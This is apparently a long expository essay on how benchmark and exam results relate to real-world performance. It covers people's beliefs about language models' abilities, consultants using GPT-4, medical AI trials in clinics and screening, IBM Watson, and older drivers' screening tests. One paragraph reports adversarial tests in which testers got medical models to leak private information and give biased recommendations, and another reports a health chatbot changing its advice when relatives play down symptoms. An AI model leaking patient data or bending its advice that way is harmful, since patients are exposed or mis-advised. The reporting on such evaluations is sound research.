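Vafa and colleagues use the term *human generalization function* for the rule that leads people from the answer to the new belief. For most random pairs of questions, $\Delta$ was zero. People don't usually think, for example, that knowing about a sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs likely to change people's minds.

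Those changes followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model's answer was right did so 60% of the time, so the content of the questions mattered a good deal.

Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their view after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. If a model answers an easy question about colours correctly, people are unlikely to change their view of its ability in chemistry, but they may well do so if it answers wrongly. This can be sensible, because someone who already expected a right answer learns little from seeing one.

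### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues note that people decide which questions to give a model, so its results depend on what they expect of it as well as on its ability. Suppose a firm has 100 questions on arithmetic, 50 on ordinary calculus, and 50 on multivariable calculus, which is more advanced. Model A gets all the arithmetic right and nothing else. Model B gets the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus right but fails at ordinary calculus, so it does at least as well as A on every question.

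A user who tries A soon discovers its limits and gives it only the arithmetic, which produces 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The same user sees B solve advanced calculus, assumes that it can do the easier kind, and gives it everything. B produces 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth £1 and a wrong one costs £$c$, A is worth £100 and B is worth

$$150 - 50c.$$

B is therefore worse in use whenever a wrong answer costs more than a right one is worth. At $c = 5$, B loses the firm £100, but it would have earned the firm £150 if the user had known where to stop. Handing over a question makes money on average only if the chance of a right answer is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 83% for $c = 5$ and 99% for $c = 99$.

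To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would expect, then scored how well those expectations matched the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest (0.466). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 compared with 0.379). A capable model gets more of the first questions right, which makes people more confident about its other answers, including the wrong ones.

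The reversal is slight. At that weighting, the score almost entirely reflects people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and about 61% confident in Alpaca's. A gap this small, calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, is weak evidence that people misjudge capable models more. It's much clearer that people would have failed to foresee the errors of all eight models (all now obsolete), since the other six scored between these two.

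### What is hard for people and what is hard for AI

In the calculus example, the user goes wrong by assuming that a model that can do something hard can also do something easier. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. If $\delta_H$ is how difficult people find a task and $\delta_A$ how difficult an AI system finds it, they suppose that people judge its difficulty for the system to be

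$$\lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 for someone who doesn't project at all to 1 for someone who thinks only of human difficulty.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and did about as well on problems that most people failed as on those that nearly everyone solved. But people put its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy ones and underestimated it on the hard ones.

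The participants then predicted how ChatGPT would do on one problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different one, and revised their prediction. The estimates imply that a success on a very hard problem raised their confidence about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one. In this experiment, impressive successes therefore distorted people's expectations more than foolish mistakes did.

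*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. This seems to conflict with the finding that most answers don't change anyone's expectations about most other questions. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that both findings could hold if people think mathematics and physics draw on much the same ability, but mathematics and literature do not. People would then generalize freely within a subject and hardly at all between distant ones.

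### A parenting chatbot's mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have already checked, so it can't invent bad advice, but it sometimes gives a good answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy may get advice about whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car, or about the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the first is a mistake a person might make.

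The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. One group saw mistakes that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable, and the other saw mistakes that were just as useless but less reasonable. In the second group, belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. When participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of the second group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the first. Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the second group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the first (about 15) used it, so the effect on lasting use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

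Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain the difference between their judgments. But the parents didn't know that, so the difference doesn't show that they reasoned badly. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the absurdity of a mistake gave the parents little information about Dewey, because Dewey measures similarity between texts differently than a person does. But they didn't compare how often good and bad chatbots make absurd mistakes, which determines how much such a mistake should count in general.

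They also decline to call projection a bias. Someone new to a system knows little about it, so human performance is a familiar place to start. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid some false expectations, but would learn more slowly and might put off using a helpful system. Which approach is better depends on how closely a task's difficulty for the system follows its difficulty for people. The two were barely related in the mathematics experiment, but the relationship may be stronger for other systems and tasks.

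The harm a mistake does is also separate from what people can infer from it about a system's ability. A parent who asks which car seat to buy and gets advice about baby food, or about where to install the seat, can easily tell that the system answered a different question and ask again. A plausible recommendation of an unsafe seat would be harder to recognise as a mistake. If users catch absurd mistakes and miss plausible ones, then of two systems with the same error rate, the one whose errors all look reasonable could be more dangerous.

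People may also forgive errors that look hard to avoid. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that evaluators will be more lenient when a system misses someone who is far away, partly hidden or badly lit. This leniency would be reasonable when comparing two detectors tested on different images, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a system is ready to drive trains at night, when many of the people on the track will be badly lit.

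### Consultants and the jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) measured how well professionals worked when they used an AI system on tasks it was good at and tasks it was bad at. Their 2023 experiment used the April version of GPT-4, a very old model by now. They introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks on which AI improves people's work and tasks on which it worsens it. The boundary is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

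The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, including dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 30% higher.

The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with an average of about 65% of those who used it. Yet graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' advice clearer and more persuasive, even when it was wrong. A manager who judged the consultants by how well they argued would have trusted the less accurate group more.

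The researchers designed the second task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. The 19-point loss therefore measures how much harm AI did on one chosen task, not how often consultants meet such tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the loss to consultants relying too heavily on the model, which is plausible, since those with GPT-4 also spent 18% to 30% less time on the task. But different consultants did the two tasks, so nobody succeeded with GPT-4 on the shoe task before failing with it on the brand task. The experiment shows that experts can misjudge when to rely on a model, but it does not show that they do so by generalizing from its earlier successes.

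Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can bring a task inside the frontier. A current model may well spot the details in the interviews, and then consultants using it would probably do better than those working alone. The 19-point figure can't be used to estimate the harm from today's models.

### Attempts to correct misplaced trust

Some of the consultants with GPT-4 also received videos and documents on how to use it well. On the shoe tasks, the training raised their average grade slightly, from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10. On the brand task, 60% of them were right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 without the training. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the training had no effect, so it may not be real. But there is no sign that the training helped the consultants recognise when they shouldn't use the model.

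Dreyfuss and Raux tried changing how an AI system looks. They reasoned that people who fully project human difficulty onto AI, assuming that what is harder for people is also harder for AI, will use it for everything or for nothing. If the AI beats people at hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and must beat people at easy ones too. A system that seems less human might discourage this reasoning.

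In their experiment, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI system, and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to assign easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI system. Half the participants saw the system presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw it presented as a "black box".

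| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for all problems | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The remedy seems to work, but the evidence is thin, with fewer than 60 people in each group. In an earlier and larger sample, the black box also reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the problems more clearly the second time.

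Using AI for everything was also an understandable mistake. If a participant gave 15 of the easy problems to people and 15 to the AI system, the AI system would do at least as well as the people about three times in ten by luck. The mistake also lowered scores only slightly. On a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems, using AI throughout would produce 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using people throughout. But this kind of luck affected both groups, so it doesn't explain why Morgan's users made the mistake more often.

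These results suggest that people correct their expectations of a system slowly as they gain experience with it, especially when they see only whether each answer was right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* likewise found that people did not form a full picture of an AI system's strengths and weaknesses. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest adding simple disclaimers about a system's pattern of performance, and Vafa and colleagues suggest interfaces that help people see where a model does well, but neither team tested its suggestion. As with benchmark scores, separate results for each kind of task would help more than an overall figure.

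Developers could also change the system to suit the way people use it. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, use a theoretical model to argue that an AI system's value depends on the decisions people make around it, and that training it for the highest overall accuracy is generally not the best policy. In the calculus example, suppose the developer retrains model B to decline all 50 ordinary calculus questions, and it also starts declining 10 advanced ones it could have solved. It now answers 140 of the 200 questions correctly instead of 150, but it gives no wrong answers. Since each error costs £5, the firm earns £140 instead of losing £100, even if the user still gives model B every question.

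## Medicine: from exams to patients

Doctors have to pass exams before they treat patients on their own, and researchers can use hospital records to check whether the exams predict how those patients fare. They have linked doctors' scores to their patients' deaths. They have also begun testing AI systems under conditions increasingly close to real care, from altered exam questions to working clinics.

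### Doctors' scores and their patients' deaths

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who care for hospital inpatients) who had recently finished residency, the years of supervised work after medical school in the United States. The study covered 455,120 hospitalizations, mostly of elderly people, and compared each doctor's score on the internal medicine certification exam with their supervisors' ratings at the end of residency.

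Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had an 8.0% lower death rate within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. Patients of the top-scoring doctors also had 9.3% fewer readmissions within seven days. At 30 days, their death rate was only 3.5% lower, and readmissions did not differ significantly.

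Across a country, that difference amounts to many lives, but it is small compared with the effect of luck on one doctor's record. The doctors averaged 66 of these hospitalizations each. If a top-quarter doctor and a bottom-quarter doctor each treated that many patients, the top-quarter doctor would have fewer deaths about 44% of the time and more about 37% of the time. Range restriction may also have weakened the link, since these doctors had all passed earlier exams.

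Supervisors' ratings were not significantly linked to any of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7% higher seven-day death rate than patients of low-rated ones, with an interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The result is still surprising because tests that resemble the work tend to predict performance best in other jobs, and these supervisors had watched the trainees treat real patients.

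The problem may lie in how supervisors rate trainees. Even their ratings of medical knowledge, which the exam also tests, didn't predict outcomes. Everyone takes the same exam, but each residency programme rates its own trainees, so a "high" from a lenient programme may mean the same as a "medium" from a strict one.

Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the exam and so has an interest in the result. In a second study, described in ABIM (2025), Gray and others examined the board's newer continuing assessment, in which doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months. In more than 260,000 hospitalizations, patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter again had an 8% lower seven-day death rate. Since doctors may look things up during this assessment, the link between scores and death rates probably reflects more than memorised facts. But the study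 used outcomes from the two years before the doctors took the assessment, so it doesn't show that scores predict later performance.

Residency programmes select applicants partly by their licensing scores, so a small difference in scores can also lead to better training and better jobs, which may be what helps the patients. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a post on a medical education blog, makes this objection to a similar study of the US licensing exam by staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners. The post also objects that a whole team treats each patient, and that a doctor's sex predicted patient deaths in that study more strongly than a sizeable difference in scores did.

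These objections apply less to Gray and colleagues' study, which compared doctors within the same hospital and so removed the advantage of working at a better one. Doctors take the certification exam after residency, so their scores can't have helped them get their training places. But doctors who do well on it probably also did well on earlier exams that could have helped.

A hospital choosing among doctors can use exam scores whether they reflect ability or the training that earlier scores made possible. The distinction matters much more for AI, because a model that passes an exam doesn't go on to train at a good teaching hospital. Everyone in Gray and colleagues' study had also spent years treating patients under supervision, so the study can't show what a high score means without that experience.

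### Altering the exam questions

A model's exam score is better evidence of medical reasoning if it holds up when the questions are changed but the medicine they test is not. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues changed multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". Leading models' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

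Doctors might also do somewhat worse on such questions, because it's easier to recognise a right answer than to rule out every option. But someone who works out the diagnosis first and then looks for it in the list should not lose a third of their marks. The models probably got many of their marks by picking the option that looked most like an answer.

The cardiologist Eric Topol and colleagues tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that combine text with medical images. The models could sometimes guess the right answer after the researchers removed key information, yet slight changes to a prompt could confuse them. They also gave convincing explanations with faulty reasoning. Asadi and colleagues similarly found that models kept much of their score on image benchmarks without the images. Topol (2026) concluded that the models are "not ready".

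The tests support that claim if it means nobody has shown that the models are ready. They undermine the exam score as evidence by showing that a model can earn marks without the ability the exam is meant to measure. But they don't show how the models would do in any particular clinic, and using an altered exam to conclude that a model would fail there requires the same kind of leap as using the original to conclude that it would succeed.

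The highest failure rates come from tests that search for weaknesses. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) got medical models to leak private information in 86% of scenarios. In 81% of fairness tests, they changed the models' recommendations by adding cues that invite biased thinking. These figures show how easily a determined tester can cause such failures, which matters to a hospital worried about malicious users. They don't measure how often the failures would occur among ordinary patients.

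### Cases that have to be investigated

An exam question usually supplies the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a benchmark that includes these decisions, built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and must request everything else from a separate model, which reveals a finding only when asked for it. The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests.

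Microsoft built a system for such cases called MAI-DxO, which has a language model act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and choose the next test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results in October, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Doctors found it in 22% of cases when they worked from memory and in 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

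The system's lead over doctors depends heavily on the conditions. It was 3.8 times as accurate as doctors working from memory, 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with references, and 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on the ordinary emergency cases. TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* reports that doctors in the 2025 version of the test had no references, tools or colleagues, and scored 19.9%. Even the newer comparison left out specialists, who would normally take over many of the difficult cases. The lead is still large, and the result on emergency cases shows that it isn't limited to rare diseases.

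The simulation leaves out much of what makes dealing with patients difficult. The second model answers precise medical questions from a written record, but a real patient may misunderstand the question, forget when the pain began, or not mention how much they drink. The score also measures only whether the diagnosis was right, not whether treatment succeeded.

Another experiment used the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors. The researchers graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission to the hospital. However, staff had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down, which the model might have to do itself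 in another role. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly while doctors assess them independently.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with people who had no medical training. They gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Participants chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

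The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but less well when people described it to them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

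Participants who used the chatbots did much worse than the models themselves. Fewer than 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition, whichever of the three chatbots they used. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time. People with chatbots did about as well as the control group at choosing what to do, and most people in both groups chose wrongly.

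Some necessary information never reached the models, and 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read began with only part of it. Participants also failed to use correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers. People were therefore hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

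The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. For each scenario, they collected exam questions on the same medical topic. The models scored higher on these questions than participants did on the scenarios in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. Simulated patients, played by a language model, also did better than real participants, and their results only weakly predicted those of the real participants.

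The gap between exam scores and results with users is convincing, at least for these models. Because the 30 combinations involve only three models, the lack of correlation mostly shows that exam questions can't predict which *scenarios* people will find hard. It can't show whether models with higher exam scores are generally more helpful to the public.

All three models are now obsolete, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also pretending to be ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a few paragraphs can convey, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

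Ramaswamy (2026) found related problems in a newer product, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for medical questions. When tested on case descriptions, it missed some high-risk emergencies. It also displayed crisis messages more often when people with suicidal thoughts described no specific method than when they described one. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms. Relatives commonly do this, so the weakness could matter in ordinary use even if nobody is trying to mislead the system.

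### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a language model into its record system. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, checks what the clinician enters at each stage of a visit. It shows green for no problems, yellow for advice, and red for a problem that the clinician must look at before continuing. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to run the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

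*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which used GPT-4o. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made GPT-4o.

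The study's figures help explain why fewer errors didn't clearly lead to better health. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, the reviewers must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of patients seen without the tool reported still feeling unwell. Most of the errors therefore had no effect that patients noticed, perhaps because many common illnesses get better on their own.

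Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in which 52 of Penda's clinical officers had access to the tool and 51 did not. Expert reviewers again preferred the records of officers who had the tool, and the odds that they rated those officers' treatment plans appropriate were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

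Those two percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, but they aren't adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. At one clinic, the AI group treated 329 of the 353 patients in the analysis, and at another the control group treated 585 of 675. If treatment fails more often at clinics where the AI group saw most of the patients, that group will look worse even if the tool helps. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the result wasn't statistically significant (95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase).

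The trial was too small to settle the matter. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. To have 80% power to detect a fall in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. If the tool cut failures by a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial would need about 17,300 patients in each group. This one had about 4,650, which gives it only about a 30% chance of detecting such a benefit. It had 80% power only if failures fell to about 1.3%, a reduction of more than a third. These figures are slightly optimistic because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each adds less information.

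Rare harms are even harder to rule out. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths during the trial to the tool. But finding no such harm among about 4,700 patients rules out only rates above roughly one in 1,600.

Clinicians also ignored much of the tool's advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which it had shown a red alert. They judged 92% of its outputs safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but it would help little if clinicians kept ignoring the advice.

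A study at two Nigerian clinics casts doubt on the ratings themselves. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers draft a care plan for each patient, then showed them a model's feedback and let them revise the plan. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. Academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but clinic doctors who examined and treated the same patients saw little or no improvement. Neither group of doctors knew which plans had AI assistance.

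AI feedback also had mixed effects on laboratory testing. Among tests that came back negative, health workers with AI feedback ordered fewer for malaria but more for urinary infections and anaemia. They didn't detect significantly more disease.

The Kenyan reviewers also judged care from records. Language models are good at writing complete, well-organised plans, which a reviewer who never meets the patient may mistake for better care. The improvements in Kenya may still be real, since clinics and tools differ, but doctors who examined the patients could better confirm them.

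### From a quiz show to cancer care

IBM moved much faster from success in a game to a product for hospitals. In February 2011, its Watson system beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson searched a huge store of text for possible answers, scored each one on the evidence, and buzzed only when its confidence score was high enough. In one final round, where every contestant had to answer, it gave Toronto as its response to a clue about US cities. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) reports that IBM announced plans to take Watson into medicine the day after its victory.

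The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, then put the project on hold (Matthew Herper, 2017, *MD Anderson Benches IBM Watson in Setback for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*). University auditors criticised how the centre had handled contracts and payments, but said they were not judging whether the technology worked. The halt is therefore weak evidence about Watson's ability.

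IBM developed another product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sold it to dozens of hospitals around the world. In *IBM pitched its Watson supercomputer as a revolution in cancer care. It's nowhere close* (2017), Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT found that the product's advice depended heavily on training by the centre's doctors, and that IBM had published no study of how it affected doctors or patients. A Danish hospital dropped the product after the hospital's own doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases.

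The following year, Ross and Swetlitz reported on internal documents in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*. The New York doctors had trained the product on a few invented patients instead of real ones. In one example, a man with lung cancer was bleeding severely, and the product recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this recommendation came from testing, not from a real patient's care.

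Results elsewhere looked much better. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared the product with a panel of cancer doctors in Bengaluru, India, and found agreement in 93% of 638 cases. They counted a case as agreement if the panel chose a treatment that Watson either recommended or listed for consideration.

But agreement with doctors is only indirect evidence of good treatment. The Danish doctors may have disagreed with Watson because they followed different guidelines, and the Indian doctors may have shared some of the New York doctors' mistakes. Neither comparison shows whether patients would have lived longer if their doctors had followed Watson's advice.

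Watson's victory on television was impressive evidence that it could find facts in text. A quiz clue has one agreed answer, usually written down somewhere, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete, and experts may disagree about the best treatment even when they have all the facts. Ariane 5 carried nearly the same software as Ariane 4, but Watson for Oncology had less in common with the quiz system, because its recommendations came largely from what a group of doctors in New York had taught it.

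### Testing AI in breast screening

Breast screening is better suited to a direct trial, because the task is well defined and clinics repeat it many thousands of times. The history of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, shows why such a trial is worthwhile. US regulators approved the software in 1998, and most American clinics came to use it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) later compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with or without it. Radiologists detected about 4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

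In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system in Sweden's ordinary screening programme. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI system estimated the risk of cancer, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

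The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed, so a dangerous fault in the AI procedure should raise the number. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

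The difference isn't statistically significant, just as in the Kenyan trial. But the Swedish researchers wanted to know whether a procedure that needed less of radiologists' time was about as safe as the old one, and they had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval excludes an increase that large, so the trial met its goal. Earlier results from the same trial had shown that the AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

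Radiologists using AI also detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, without more false alarms. The percentage is calculated as

$$\text{share detected} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}},$$

which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Even if the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, the share would have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, so the number of interval cancers is a safer guide to the benefit than the share detected.

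The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died, which would take many more years. It tested one system alongside Swedish radiologists, in a programme where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States usually only one does, so an American clinic couldn't expect the same reduction in readings and would need its own evidence on how many cancers the system helps to find.

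## Driving: from screening tests and safe miles to new roads

Doctors often have to judge whether an older patient is still fit to drive. The standard test is a drive in traffic with a trained assessor, but that takes time and money, so researchers have developed short indoor tests. With an automated car, the evidence is usually closer to the task being judged, because the car has already driven and its developer wants to know how well it will drive on other roads.

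### Eight tests and a drive

In the Trail Making Test B, people draw a line connecting alternating numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as they can. The Useful Field of View test measures how quickly they can take in two things on a screen at once, one in the centre and one near the edge. Neither test involves driving, but both partly predict how well people drive. Olivio Clay and colleagues (2005) combined eight studies in *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Useful Field of View and Driving Performance in Older Adults* and found that worse scores went with worse driving, with an average effect of 0.945 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a bad driver would score worse than a good one about 75% of the time.

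Other meta-analyses, such as Jane Mathias and Leanne Lucas's *Cognitive Predictors of Unsafe Driving in Older Drivers* (2009), have compared many tests, including Trail Making. In *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults* (2020), Anstey, Eramudugolla and colleagues object that the studies behind such comparisons differed in who took part and how many of the participants were unsafe drivers. They therefore gave the same 560 drivers eight tests. The drivers were volunteers aged 63 to 94 in Canberra and Brisbane, and some had eye disease or cognitive impairment.

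Each volunteer also drove for 50 minutes on open roads in a car with dual brakes. An occupational therapist who didn't know the test results rated their safety from 1 to 10. Sixty-eight people (12.1%) scored 3 or lower, which counted as unsafe. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe drivers who failed a test, and *specificity* is the share of safe drivers who passed it.

| Test | What it involves | Sensitivity | Specificity |
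|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-D | Reacting to colours, seeing motion, standing still | 77% | 82% |
| Trail Making B | Joining numbers and letters in turn | 75% | 64% |
| Hazard perception | Spotting hazards in videos of traffic | 75% | 57% |
| Maze | Solving a maze on paper | 67% | 61% |
| DriveSafe Intersections | Multiple-choice questions on road law | 67% | 54% |
| DriveSafe | Recalling the traffic in pictures of a roundabout | 59% | 79% |
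| Useful Field of View | Taking in two things on a screen at once | 51% | 86% |
| Road Law | 14 questions about road safety | 30% | 89% |

Tests that looked more like driving did not reliably work better. The best test was the Multi-D, which includes a part where people stand while a device measures how much they sway. The Multi-D did better than videos of traffic and much better than questions about the rules of the road. Like the simulator for keyhole surgery, it probably draws on abilities that limit performance in the real task. Most people who have driven for 50 years know the rules, but their balance and reactions may have declined.

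The share of drivers a test classifies correctly can also mislead. The Road Law test had the highest share, at 82.1%, but it missed 70% of the unsafe drivers. Since 87.9% of the drivers were safe, passing everyone would have classified more of them correctly. This also makes it less impressive that more than 90% of the people who passed each test drove safely.

### Most people who fail could still drive safely

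Suppose an authority gives the Multi-D to 1,000 older drivers, of whom 5% are unsafe, close to the 5.4% found in an earlier study cited by Anstey and colleagues. Of the 50 unsafe drivers, 39 would fail, but so would 170 of the 950 safe ones, so about four in five of those who failed would be safe drivers. The next table gives this proportion for three tests. Its last column assumes that 31% of drivers are unsafe, the share another study found among veterans whom doctors had referred to a driving clinic.

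| Test | Safe drivers among those who fail, if 5% of all drivers are unsafe | In the Australian study | If 31% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-D | 82% | 67% | 34% |
| Useful Field of View | 84% | 67% | 39% |
| Trail Making B | 90% | 78% | 52% |

Combining tests helps only a little. The best combination (Multi-D, Useful Field of View and hazard perception) had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%. If 5% of all drivers were unsafe, 79% of those who failed would still be safe drivers.

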